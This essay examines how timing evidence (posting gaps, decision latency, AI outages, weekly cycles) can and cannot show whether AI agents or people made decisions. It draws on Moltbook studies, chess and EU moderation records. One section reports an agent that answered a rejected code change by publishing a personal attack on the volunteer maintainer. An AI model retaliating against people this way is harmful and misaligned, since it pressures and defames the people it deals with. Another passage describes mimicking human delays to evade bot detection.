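It is often hard to tell actions an agent takes on its own from those a person prompts. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an experiment with agents running on OpenClaw, the software behind most of the agents discussed here. The agents had schedulers that would have let them act alone, but they surprised the researchers by rarely doing so and repeatedly asking their operators for detailed instructions. Most of the actions that looked autonomous involved a person who had noticed a failure, restarted a job or sent the agent a message such as "check email". Technical problems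 may partly explain why the agents relied on people.

### Moltbook and its heartbeat

Most of the evidence on the timing of agents' activity comes from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. It resembles Reddit, but agents write the posts and comments, and people are only supposed to watch. Within days it claimed to have 1.5 million agents. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), the security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people owned them. Most of the agents never posted. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected the forum's posts on 2 February for *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* and found 20,894 agents that had written at least one.

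Some of these may not have been agents. Moltbook's documentation says that people cannot post directly, but Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, cite a Reuters report that the platform did little or nothing to verify this. They therefore decline to say who was behind any of the activity, and consider it impossible to distinguish human prompting from agent autonomy using public traces alone.

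Timing looks promising as evidence because the heartbeat wakes an agent at intervals, but researchers report very different intervals. Li, whose study of Moltbook is the best-known attempt to use timing this way, gives a minimum of four hours between visits to the forum. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) reports a default of 30 minutes, based on OpenClaw's source code. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) quote Moltbook instructions for agents to check the forum every 30 minutes. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents that researchers ran every 20 minutes, restarting some sessions by hand because of technical limits.

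These figures can all be right, because OpenClaw's general heartbeat and the interval between visits to Moltbook are separate settings that operators can change. Moltbook also changed its instructions six times in 40 days, according to archived copies studied by Zerhoudi and colleagues. They report that daily posting halved after Moltbook redesigned the heartbeat at the start of March. The people who ran the platform thus changed the timing of thousands of agents without directing individual posts.

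New instructions that change how often an agent posts can make an automatic schedule look irregular. Suppose an agent makes half its posts exactly four hours apart, then receives new instructions and makes the other half exactly 30 minutes apart. The coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps is zero within each half but 0.78 over the whole period.

### Regular gaps as a sign of autonomy

Li reasoned that an agent left to its heartbeat would post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person would prompt it at irregular times. Li calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the intervals between each agent's posts, leaving out comments because agents can answer a mention without waiting for the next heartbeat. Li also excluded agents with fewer than five posts, which were 82% of the agents in the 14 days of data. Of the 9,838 that remained, Li classed the 15.3% with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous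 and the 54.8% with a CoV above 1.0 as human-influenced. The other 29.9% were mixed.

Li then traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness, a crustacean religion called Crustafarianism and manifestos against humanity, to the agents that first posted them. None began with an agent classed as autonomous. Three began with agents whose CoV was above 1.0 and one with an agent at 0.88. The agents behind the other two had posted too rarely to classify. Li concluded that people had probably staged much of what the press reported as spontaneous machine behavior.

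That may well be true, but these origins are weak evidence for it. Only 15.3% of the classified agents counted as autonomous, so a random sample of four would have about an even chance of including no autonomous agents.

The classification has a more basic difficulty, which is that a heartbeat gives an agent the opportunity to post and does not oblige it to. Suppose an agent wakes at perfectly regular intervals and posts on a share p of those occasions, deciding afresh each time. Measured in heartbeats, the gaps between its posts have a mean of 1/p and a variance of (1 − p)/p². The CoV is therefore

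CoV = √(1 − p)

which gives the following results for an agent that nobody is directing:

| Share of heartbeats on which the agent posts | CoV | Li's category |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | Autonomous |
| 80% | 0.45 | Autonomous |
| 50% | 0.71 | Mixed |
| 10% | 0.95 | Mixed |

An agent has to post on more than three quarters of its heartbeats to count as autonomous. One that often reads the forum and chooses not to post, which is arguably more independent behavior, is classified as mixed. But selective posting can't raise the CoV above 1.0, so something else must explain the agents in Li's largest category.

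Human-directed posts can also be mistaken for autonomous ones. Li acknowledges that an operator could send prompts on a fixed schedule. An operator could also write a week's posts on Sunday and have the agent publish one every four hours, and the CoV would be close to zero.

People also influence agents in ways that don't affect when the agents post. Luo and colleagues matched 10,659 agents to their owners' Twitter accounts and compared their writing on 43 features, such as topics, values and sentence length. The agents resembled their own owners more than randomly chosen users. This was true even of agents whose owners had written no public description for them, so Luo and colleagues think that agents pick up much of the resemblance from everyday work for their owners. For example, an agent may post about cryptocurrency on every heartbeat because its owner talks mostly about cryptocurrency.

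### The shutdown

Li had no list of posts that people were known to have prompted, and needed another way to check the classification. Content and ownership didn't provide one. The paper, which seems to combine text from more than one version, in one place cites both as strong support for the timing categories. Elsewhere it reports no significant association between timing and content, with a Cramér's V of 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, and gives the same value for ownership. Li takes this as a sign that the signals measure different things, but it could equally mean that the timing categories don't measure human influence.

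The main check came from an unplanned shutdown on 31 January, when Moltbook went offline after Wiz discovered that anyone could read its database, including the keys that controlled the agents. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours. The forum reset every agent's key before reopening. In the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% of the authors who posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this as confirmation that people were closely involved with the irregular agents and brought them back first.

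But every agent needed a person to reconnect it, including those that had run entirely on their heartbeats. A quick return shows that an operator was paying attention that day. The same operator might have pasted in the new key and then left the agent alone for a week.

The comparison figure is also puzzling. Li counted 54.8% of the classified agents as irregular, but the paper gives the overall share as 36.9% here without explaining the difference. Against a 54.8% baseline, the early returners would still be unusually irregular, but the difference would shrink from 51 percentage points to 33.

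Li's date for the restart may also be wrong. Li puts the shutdown at 17:35 UTC on 31 January and the restart at 13:25 on 3 February, almost 68 hours later. But Li's data include comments from 2 February, so a restart on that day seems more likely, which would make the shutdown about 44 hours long. If so, and if the analysis used 3 February, its "first six hours" began a full day after the forum reopened.

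The most serious objection is that the shutdown makes agents look irregular. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but not the long gap that the shutdown caused for everyone. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the full 14 days, except while the forum was down, would have 73 gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours. Its CoV would be 1.02, so Li's method would class it as human-influenced despite its regular schedule. The CoV is generally higher with fewer posts. For example, 20 gaps of four hours and one of 44 give 1.44.

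Every agent that returned after the shutdown had this gap in its record, while agents that registered afterwards did not. The gap would tend to make returning agents look irregular however their operators ran them, which could produce much of the result that Li took as confirmation. The gap would also help explain why the share of autonomous agents varied so much with the period examined, from 9.2% before the shutdown to as much as 47.9% after it.

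Li collected the data and wrote the paper in under three weeks, relying heavily on AI tools, and warned that errors might remain. The agents with very even gaps probably ran on schedulers, but the 54.8% figure is not a usable estimate of the share of agents that people directed.

### Irregular gaps as a sign of software

Li took irregular timing to suggest a person, but Zerhoudi and colleagues took it as a sign of automation, because the agents they studied acted in rapid bursts separated by idle periods. Their analysis, published in April 2026, covered 1.3 million Moltbook posts and 6.7 million comments. Of the 100 most active agents still running near the end of the period, 99 had a CoV of 0.7 or more for the gaps between their actions.

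The difference lies in the length of the gaps, which the CoV does not reflect. The median gap was below four minutes for these agents and below one minute for many of them. About 26% of gaps were shorter than a second. The busiest agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than anyone can type. Li's method could not have detected such bursts because it dropped comments and gaps of under a second, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other. Together they show that a high CoV is compatible with a person when the gaps last hours and with a script when they last milliseconds.

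A gap of 0.012 seconds is also too short for a language model to read a post and write a reply before starting on the next. Either the text was ready in advance or many processes were running at once. Zerhoudi and colleagues suspect that scripts sent the comments in batches, and found that comments shared very few words with the posts they answered. Some accounts on a forum for AI agents may therefore have been ordinary bots, more like the Twitter spammers of 2012 than agents that make choices.

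The sub-second gaps are convincing on their own, and the formal test adds less than it appears to. They pooled 545,833 gaps from the 100 agents, compared them with the gaps a Poisson process would produce, and decisively rejected random timing. But pooling agents that act at different rates would give too many short gaps and too many long ones even if each agent's timing were random.

In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) also treats machine-like traces as evidence against human control. She used a dataset with timestamps finer than a second to identify three Moltbook agents whose "machine signatures", in her view, ruled out a human puppeteer. Posting speed can show that nobody typed each post, but an operator could still have told the agent the night before what to argue for.

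The clearest case of human direction on Moltbook involved rapid automated commenting. Li found four accounts that had written 131,399 comments, almost all on 5 February. These made up about 32% of the comments in the first part of the data. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. One script working through a list of posts would explain this well, and independent agents would be very unlikely to do it by chance. Presumably, someone decided to flood the forum and used a program to do it.

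Posting hours are just as hard to interpret. Price and colleagues found that 54.8% of posts fell in the six busiest hours of the day, where an even spread would put 25%. These peaks might reflect people prompting agents while awake, or they may simply show when people signed up their agents. The second explanation is possible because the typical account was active for only about two and a half minutes between its first action and its last, and an owner has to be awake to sign up an agent even if the agent then writes its first post unaided.

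### Agents in marketplaces

Moltbook is an odd place, where many operators were experimenting or showing off. Two studies of online markets looked at activity with money attached.

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 job offers on RentAHuman.ai, a site that opened in February 2026 for AI agents to hire people. According to the site's own identifiers, 99 offers came through channels meant for software and 204 through the ordinary website. In the software channels, 42% of the gaps between consecutive offers were under a minute, and the median gap was four minutes. On the website, 17% were under a minute, and the median was about 34 minutes. One account posted 20 offers with a median gap of 28 seconds.

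Mehta and Deshkumar consider this too fast for typical manual posting, but caution that a person can also use a software channel, or may be supervising an agent that uses one. Someone with 20 offers already written could also paste them in at that pace. They therefore looked for other signs, such as near-identical titles and the addresses where workers had to send their results. One set of offers asked people to telephone an organization and submit what they learned to an address that pointed back to the sender's own computer, where a program was evidently running to receive the answers. This is better evidence of automation than the gaps between the offers, because it concerns how the results were handled. Even so, a person may have designed the whole process and chosen whom to call.

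Long and Huang (2026), in *Manufactured Authenticity*, studied Pump.fun, a site where anyone can create a cryptocurrency token in seconds. They cite Li's work as a reason to treat regular timing as consistent with automation. They formed four groups from 50,895 wallets (the accounts that create tokens) with at least 15 launches each, based on launch speed and token descriptions. They did not use launch hour or weekday to form the groups, so those measures provide separate information about each group.

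The fastest group launched a median of 29 tokens per active day, about five minutes apart. Its launches were the most concentrated of any group, although by the usual standards for hourly profiles it should have been active around the clock. Its median entropy was 1.97 bits out of a possible 4.58, equivalent to an even spread over about four hours of the day. Its weekend share was zero, presumably also a median across wallets. The slowest group, which Long and Huang call "organic-style", had an entropy of 2.98 bits and made 21% of its launches at weekends.

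The wallets that launched tokens fastest appeared to be active for the fewest hours of the day, probably because they did not last long. Their median age was about seven days, compared with 62 for the organic-style wallets, and 29 launches at five-minute intervals take only about two and a half hours. If someone abandons a wallet after one afternoon, its record includes no nights or weekends to examine. An operator could run the same program continuously through a series of new wallets, and each would appear to belong to a person who worked for a few hours and then stopped. Long and Huang don't know which wallets were automated, and say that their groups describe only behavior.

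### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. A volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word attack on his character on its own blog, apparently to shame him into accepting the code. It later posted an apology.

In his series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer describes collecting the agent's activity on the code-sharing site GitHub to find out whether a person had been behind the attack. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into this stretch. He called the pattern good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, but said it was still unclear whether its operator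 had ordered the post.

He also plotted the agent's activity by hour of the day but decided the plot was of little use. The agent was often responding to other people, so the plot mostly reflected when users in the United States were awake.

The operator then came forward anonymously. By this account, the agent was a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told it to create its own scheduled reminders for almost everything, including looking for projects, answering comments and blogging. Supervision consisted of messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its work, the usual answer was "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication, and said that the only reaction to the complaints that followed was to tell the agent to "act more professional".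 (One line of the statement actually reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing.)

This account fits the activity record well, because reminders that the agent managed itself would keep it working through the night. But in a later part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer put the odds at only 75% that the agent had written and published the attack without instruction or approval. He gave 20% to the operator having directed or approved it, and 5% to a person having written it while pretending to be an agent, or having prompted it by hand in a chat.

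The timing evidence bears mainly on the last of these. A person could hardly have kept up regular activity for 59 hours, and the agent's long posts came too quickly for someone to have researched and written them by hand. Even so, the maintainer gave some weight to a study that, according to him, showed people posing as bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook. This appears to be Li's figure, which is instead the share of classifiable agents with irregular gaps, and he noted that it was unclear what kind of human involvement it represented.

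Timing is almost no help in distinguishing the other two possibilities. The operator could have messaged the agent at any point during the 59 hours. An instruction to retaliate against the maintainer would have taken seconds to type, and the GitHub activity would have looked the same with or without it. The maintainer's preference for the autonomous explanation, by nearly four to one, therefore has to rest on other evidence. He noted that the agent's style differed from the operator's, that it made no further attacks, and that nobody removed the post after the apology, as an attentive operator might have done. The agent's personality file also contained the instruction "Don't stand down" and described it as a "scientific programming God", which might be enough to produce a tirade without further encouragement.

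However, the operator was anonymous, had waited six days to come forward and had obvious reasons to play down any involvement. The statement came with a copy of the personality file and a few quoted messages, but not the full log of the operator's conversation with the agent. That log would have shown whether the operator sent the agent an instruction between the rejection of the code and the publication of the attack.

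## How the timing of decisions differs from the timing of posts

Latency, the time from a case's arrival to the decision on it, is better evidence of who decided than the time of a post, but outsiders can rarely measure it directly. Loan applicants and researchers who send in test applications know when the application arrived, but they can normally see only when the answer came, not when the lender decided.

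The delay they can measure has two parts. If a is the time of arrival, d the time of the decision and r the time of release, then

r − a = (d − a) + (r − d)

The time between receiving a case and posting the answer is the decision latency plus the time the organization held the finished decision. A bank that waits exactly two hours after each decision before sending the answer hides little about the latency, because the differences between slow and quick cases stay the same. Releasing answers in a batch at a set hour hides much more, because some decisions are held for minutes and others for most of a day.

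Latency also includes any time a case spends in a queue, so a case decided after a week may have received only ten minutes of attention. The same is true of the processing times that online platforms report for moderating posts.

### When many people act under one name

An organization's record usually pools the actions of many people, which changes what an analyst can infer from the gaps between actions. According to the Palm–Khintchine theorem, the combined actions of many independent people approach a Poisson process, even if each person acts in bursts, as long as each contributes only a small part of the total.

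To see why, suppose that N employees together make λ decisions an hour, so each makes λ/N. In a short window of t hours, each has a chance of about λt/N of making a decision. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − λt/N)^N ≈ e^(−λt)

which is the formula for a Poisson process. One employee may well decide three cases in quick succession, but with enough colleagues at work, the next decision on the record nearly always comes from somebody else.

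The theorem also assumes that people act independently and at a steady rate, which is roughly true of office workers only while they are at work. They go home at about the same time and take the same weekends off, so pooling doesn't remove these breaks. If a department makes 600 decisions a day at random moments between 09:00 and 17:00, the gaps within the working day average 48 seconds and have a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 1. Including the 16-hour gap each night raises the CoV to about 16.

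The tests for regular and bursty gaps are therefore of little use for a large staff. A CoV near 1 during the day would fit 200 clerks just as well as a single program answering customers who write at random times. The remaining evidence is the staff's shared schedule. The corporate Twitter accounts that Tavares and Faisal studied, typically run by more than one person, were busier on working days, while personal accounts posted about evenly throughout the week.

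A handful of people is too few for the theorem to apply, which may be why the official accounts of the Finnish organizations looked no more random than personal ones. Colleagues also respond to the same events. A product recall could set a whole department working at once, so its decisions would come in a burst no matter how many people worked there.

### Requests that arrive at night

The shared schedule is easier to interpret when the observer knows how long each request waited. Suppose an office works from 09:00 to 17:00 and needs 20 minutes per case. A request that arrives at 10:00 on Monday gets a decision at 10:20. One that arrives at 18:00 waits for the staff to return and gets a decision at 09:20 on Tuesday, 15 hours and 20 minutes later. Software that also needs 20 minutes would decide the evening request at 18:20.

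This comparison would also expose a chatbot whose replies peak in the daytime, since its latency would be the same at any hour. But batch release can spoil the comparison:

| | Request arrives Monday 10:00 | Request arrives Monday 18:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff decide | Monday 10:20 | Tuesday 09:20 |
| Software decides | Monday 10:20 | Monday 18:20 |
| Staff, with release daily at 09:00 | Tuesday 09:00 | Wednesday 09:00 |
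| Software, with release daily at 09:00 | Tuesday 09:00 | Tuesday 09:00 |
| Either, with release daily at 17:00 | Monday 17:00 | Tuesday 17:00 |

A release at 09:00 hides most of the evidence, since software no longer seems to answer anything in the evening. The one remaining trace is that the staff finish the evening request 20 minutes too late for Tuesday's release, so their answer goes out a day later than the software's. A release at 17:00 removes the difference completely, because staff and software would both get every request that arrived by 16:40 into the same batch. An organization might choose either time for an innocent reason, such as sending out its mail once a day.

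A backlog also makes the test harder. If cases wait three working days, the evening request still takes about 15 hours longer than the morning one, but the wait may change by more than that from one day to the next. The effect of weekends would be easier to detect. A request that arrived on Monday morning would get an answer on Thursday, three days later, while one that arrived on Thursday morning would get an answer on Tuesday, five days later.

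Fast answers at all hours are good evidence that a nine-to-five office isn't deciding the cases. They are much weaker evidence that no person is deciding them, since a night shift or a second office in another time zone would produce them too. A long overnight wait also doesn't show that a person made the decision, since a clerk may only be sending out a program's results.

### Easy and hard cases

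People usually take longer to decide hard cases. If an organization takes the same time over simple and hard ones, it may not be giving the hard ones much thought.

Much of the evidence comes from online chess, where websites record the time of every move and a chess program can estimate how hard each position is. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analyzed more than 12 million games. They measured how much the program Stockfish's choice of move improved when it searched deeply instead of very shallowly. Players thought longer in positions where the deeper search helped more, and the relationship was stronger among better players. In *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), skilled players in fast games were slowest when the best moves were almost equally good and quicker when one move was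 clearly superior.

Chess websites compare the time a player spends on each move with the move's difficulty to look for players who get help from a computer. Someone who copies moves from a program needs about as long to copy an obvious recapture as a brilliant sacrifice. Chess.com's *Hans Niemann Report* (2022), about suspected cheating by a grandmaster, lists this comparison among the site's checks. It requires a time for every move, and Deseret News (2022) noted that Chess.com lacked these times for the grandmaster's in-person games.

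In *Detecting Fair Play Violations in Chess Using Neural Networks*, Iavich and Kevanishvili call regular intervals between moves a major red flag. Their detector was about 98% accurate at telling human play from computer play, but it used the quality of the moves and how typical they were of human players as well as move times. The researchers also left out games in which a player combined their own ideas with a program's suggestions. An employee who reviews a machine's recommendations is doing much the same thing, so the 98% is a poor guide to how well such a test would work in an office.

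Time spent is also a poor measure of how good a decision is. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found that chess players blundered more often on moves they had spent longer on, even when they faced the same position. Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* reports a similar result for professional tournaments, where faster moves were better on average at equal difficulty. Players probably think longer when they don't know what to do. A quick decision can come from an expert who saw the answer at once, so one quick approval doesn't prove automation. It is more suspicious when hundreds of cases of very different difficulty all take four seconds.

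Software that follows a simple rule often takes the same time over every decision, but language models that reason before they answer take longer over some than others. Difficulty is therefore no longer a good test of automation. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, Davidson (2025) gave pairs of invented social media posts to 1,854 people and six reasoning models, and asked which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Some pairs were harder because both posts contained the same slur, so neither was obviously worse. People took about 31% longer over these pairs, and the models' written reasoning was between 51% and 306% longer.

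Models usually take longer to respond when they reason for longer. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) describes response time as almost proportional to the amount of text a model generates, and reports that turning on reasoning could make a model more than ten times slower. An AI system that uses reasoning to decide cases would slow down on hard ones, as a person would, and perhaps by a larger percentage.

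Other research mostly agrees. Davidson cites work by de Varda and colleagues in which the length of a model's reasoning tracked human response times on seven kinds of task, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.89. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that the effort of people and models also matched on problems that involve choosing the most likely explanation, even after allowing for the length of the question. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used made-up words, found no general correspondence between the two.

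Timing is not much use for single decisions because they are too noisy. In Davidson's data, the correlation between people's times and the models' effort was only 0.15 to 0.19 for single decisions, but 0.85 to 0.93 for averages over pairs with the same combination of slurs. An outsider would need precise times for many cases, sorted by difficulty. If a clerk's easy cases take 20 minutes and the hard ones take 31% longer, the difference is about six minutes, which would be too small to detect in a record that also includes overnight waits. By Davidson's figures, a model that needs ten seconds for an easy case would need roughly 15 to 41 seconds for a hard one.

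An operator could also fake the delays. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained a model to predict how long a person would think before each possible move, partly so that chess bots would feel human to play against. When players had less than 5% of their time left, they took 1.2 seconds per move on average and the model predicted 1.3. A version without clock data predicted 3.1 seconds, which would have made a bot detectable. The model was much less accurate on single moves, with an average error of 2.3 seconds, but an observer who compares averages wouldn't notice that. An organization with records of how long its staff used to take could do something similar.

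Latency that rises with the difficulty of a case is therefore no longer a sign of a person. If latency stays the same regardless of difficulty, that is still evidence against a careful reviewer, but also against a reasoning model. It is consistent with a simple rule, a fixed delay, or a person who approves cases without reading them.

### Outages and holidays

Interruptions can show more directly what an organization depends on. If an insurer stopped deciding claims whenever its AI supplier was offline but continued through public holidays, software would probably be making most of the decisions. The opposite pattern would suggest that staff were making them. Vandalism stayed on Wikipedia longer during ClueBot NG's outages, which is evidence of this kind. The Moltbook shutdown was harder to interpret because a person had to reconnect each agent.

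The best data so far come from financial markets. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, compared US stock trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, they found eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting about two hours on average. Trading volume fell by roughly 10%, and by more for companies that had just released news. They checked news reports to make sure no other service had failed at the same times.

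The fall didn't start immediately and became marked only about 30 minutes into an outage, so the researchers thought it unlikely that ChatGPT was placing trades directly. A program that needed ChatGPT for every order would have stopped within seconds, whereas a person using it to digest a company's results might finish what they were doing and then put off the next trade. The 10% measures how much trading depended on ChatGPT in some way, and the share of trades that ChatGPT decided could be far lower.

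Eight outages are a small sample, but a later paper, *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026), also found a decline. Private investors traded 5.6% less during ChatGPT outages, and a placebo test showed no significant effect. Cheng and colleagues had found a larger decline among professional investors than among private ones.

In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) separated the writing of trading software from its use. He compiled a registry of 5,868 AI outages and matched it with the public records of Ethereum, a blockchain on which bots compete for profitable trades. Each bot runs through a program that its operator must first release onto the blockchain, so the records show both when operators release new programs and when existing ones trade.

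On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of operators releasing a new trading program fell to 0.67 of its usual level (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.92). It was 0.66 two days later and seemed to rebound the day after that, as you'd expect if operators were catching up on delayed work. The number releasing programs of any kind, most of them unrelated to trading, barely changed. Existing bots also traded as usual, with the most common type of trade running at 0.99 of its normal rate across all providers' outages.

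Here the outage slowed the activity that involved people but did not affect the fully automated activity. Developers seem to have been waiting for their AI coding assistants, while the bots needed no AI service because they act in milliseconds and a call to a language model takes seconds. An observer who assumed that any activity unaffected by an AI outage must be human would have mistaken these bots for people.

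The evidence from a second blockchain, Base, is more mixed. Operators there released 24% fewer programs of all kinds during OpenAI's outages, but releases of trading programs were unchanged when Wu counted the outages of every provider. Wu couldn't explain why forced sales of borrowers' collateral fell to between about a quarter and a half of their normal level during outages. Prices determine when such sales are possible, so the outages may have come at quiet times. For the same reason, anyone who applies this test to an organization should count the cases that arrived during the outage as well as those the organization decided.

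Outsiders rarely know which AI provider an organization uses, so a chance match with an outage is likely. Wu's registry includes 17 companies that develop their own models. During about one hour in seven, at least one of them was having an outage that affected developers and lasted an hour or more. Anyone who compared an organization's slow afternoons with the outages at all 17 would find some that coincided.

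A lack of effect is hard to interpret too, because the organization may switch to another provider or run a model on its own computers. People can also keep habits they formed while using the tool. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down.

Drops in activity at weekends and on holidays can indicate that an operation depends on people. Wu's traders released about a quarter of their new programs at weekends at the start of 2025 and about a fifth by late 2026, compared with the 29% expected if releases were spread evenly across the week. This suggests that people on a working week were behind many of the releases, even as AI tools were becoming more common. It doesn't show how much of the code those people wrote.

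### Decisions that change with the hour

The time of day might also affect what people decide. If reviewers get tired or hungry, they could decide similar cases differently at 09:00 and at noon, whereas most software would treat them alike.

The best-known evidence is a 2011 study of parole hearings in Israel by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso. They examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges, whose days were divided into three sessions by two food breaks. The share of favorable rulings was about 65% at the start of a session, fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after a break. The researchers suggested that making one ruling after another wore the judges down and made them more likely to choose the easy option of refusing parole.

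Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in the same year that the order of the cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. These prisoners won parole about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation.

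In 2016 Glöckner raised a different objection, based on how long cases took. Favorable rulings took about seven minutes, compared with five for refusals. If judges avoided starting a case that looked long just before a break, the last cases in each session would mostly be short ones, and therefore refusals. His simulations showed that this could produce at least part of the drop in favorable rulings even if no judge was tired.

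I think a fall from 65% to nearly zero is far too large to attribute to a late lunch, and the order of cases probably explains much of it.

Outcomes that vary with the hour would be better evidence of human judgment if organizations assigned cases to hours at random, but few do. Software can also produce different outcomes at different hours, for example when a fraud filter treats purchases made at night as riskier. And if people merely approve a program's recommendations, the outcomes may not vary with the hour.

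### Approval without judgment

Timing can sometimes rule out serious human review. The average time a reviewer can have spent on each decision is at most

(number of reviewers × hours worked) / number of decisions

In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so any judgment must have gone into designing the program's rules. Cigna defended the process as a way to pay routine claims faster. The 1.2-second average came from internal documents, and the letters patients received would not have revealed it.

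Human-like timing doesn't show that a person made the decisions. A clerk who works from nine to five, spends eight minutes on each case and slows down on the difficult ones would pass all the tests described above, even if they accepted every recommendation the software made. The clerk might have spent the eight minutes checking carefully, or copying the result from one system to another.

Research gives reasons to doubt that people always check automated advice. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, which gave some of its customer service agents an AI assistant that suggested replies they were free to ignore. During the experiment, the agents increasingly adopted its suggestions in full, while partial use stayed about the same. They may have learned that the suggestions were good, or they may have stopped looking closely. In either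 case, the replies would have gone out during the agents' normal shifts.

*PAUSE* (2026) cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. The survey relied on self-reports, so it is only modest evidence of what the workers did. In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect.

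The rate at which reviewers overrule the software would be more useful, but it is also ambiguous. An employee who rejects one recommendation in a thousand may be approving the rest by habit, or the other 999 may be correct. The organization could find out which by inserting some recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the employee rejects.

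## Content moderation as a test case

In most organizations, outsiders have no way to check a guess about whether a decision was automated, but they can come much closer with social media platforms in the European Union. The eight largest together restrict more than three million posts, ads and accounts a day, and they must file a public record of each restriction with a date and a label stating whether the decision was automated. Anyone can compare the dates with the labels, although the platforms write the labels themselves.

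### What platforms must declare

The rules come from the Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in October 2022. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, go through its requirements for these records. Four provisions matter here:

| Provision | What a platform must do |
|---|---|
| Article 17 | Send users a statement of reasons when it restricts their content or account, covering the restriction, the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation and how to challenge the decision |
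| Article 24(5) | Submit these statements "without undue delay", and without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission |
| Article 16(6) | Handle reports of illegal content promptly and fairly, and tell the person who made the report if it used automation |
| Article 20(6) | Never decide a complaint about its decisions by automated means alone |

The database opened on 25 September 2023 for platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU, and smaller platforms also had to file from February 2024. Each statement has one field for whether software detected the content and another for whether the decision was "not", "partially" or "fully" automated. According to the official guidance, full automation means nobody intervened in "the entire decision-process". The guidance does not define that process, so two platforms that work in the same way could choose different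 labels.

The dates are a limited guide to how quickly a platform acted. A statement gives the day the content was posted and the day the platform acted on it, but Brandes (2026) notes in *Record Sufficiency* that the date of the action has no time attached. A post removed after one minute and a post removed after 20 hours can both show a delay of zero days. The dates also don't show when somebody reported the content, so a delay of 40 days might mean that a moderator took 40 days or that nobody complained until day 39. When the restriction applies to an account, the starting date may be the day the user registered, perhaps years before the restriction.

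The database also leaves out decisions to keep user-reported posts up, because platforms file statements only when they restrict something.

### LinkedIn's quiet weekends

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analyzed all 353.12 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. They measured how strongly each platform's daily number of actions followed a weekly cycle. This kind of analysis splits the daily counts into a slow trend, a repeating weekly pattern (S) and an irregular remainder (R). The usual formula for the strength of the cycle is

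strength = 1 − Var(R) / Var(S + R)

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The result is 0 if the days of the week make no difference and 1 if the weekly pattern explains everything apart from the trend.

LinkedIn scored 0.73, almost double the next-highest platform's score. Its moderation actions peaked around the middle of the week, dropped sharply at weekends and also declined over the Christmas holidays. Only 21% of its decisions were automated. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that activity drops at weekends because fewer moderators are working and fewer people use a site for business and jobs.

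Either cause alone could produce the whole pattern. Even a fully automated system would remove fewer posts on Saturday if users wrote fewer. The other platforms give some reason to doubt that staffing is the main cause. Snapchat reported no automation in 74% of its statements, and X (formerly Twitter) reported none in any, yet their weekly cycles were at most slightly more than half as strong as LinkedIn's. Their moderators may work shifts through the weekend, or their users may keep posting on weekends.

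A better test, which the public data would allow, is to count LinkedIn's automated and manual decisions separately for each weekday. Suppose automated decisions fell from 80 on a Wednesday to 40 on a Saturday, while manual ones fell from 300 to 60. The drop in automated decisions would suggest that the amount of offending content had halved, and the much larger drop in manual decisions would suggest that fewer moderators were working. If both fell by half, users' habits would be enough to explain the change. The test assumes that LinkedIn labels its decisions correctly and that the content handled by software is posted on similar days to the content handled by moderators.

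### A day with 732,400 decisions

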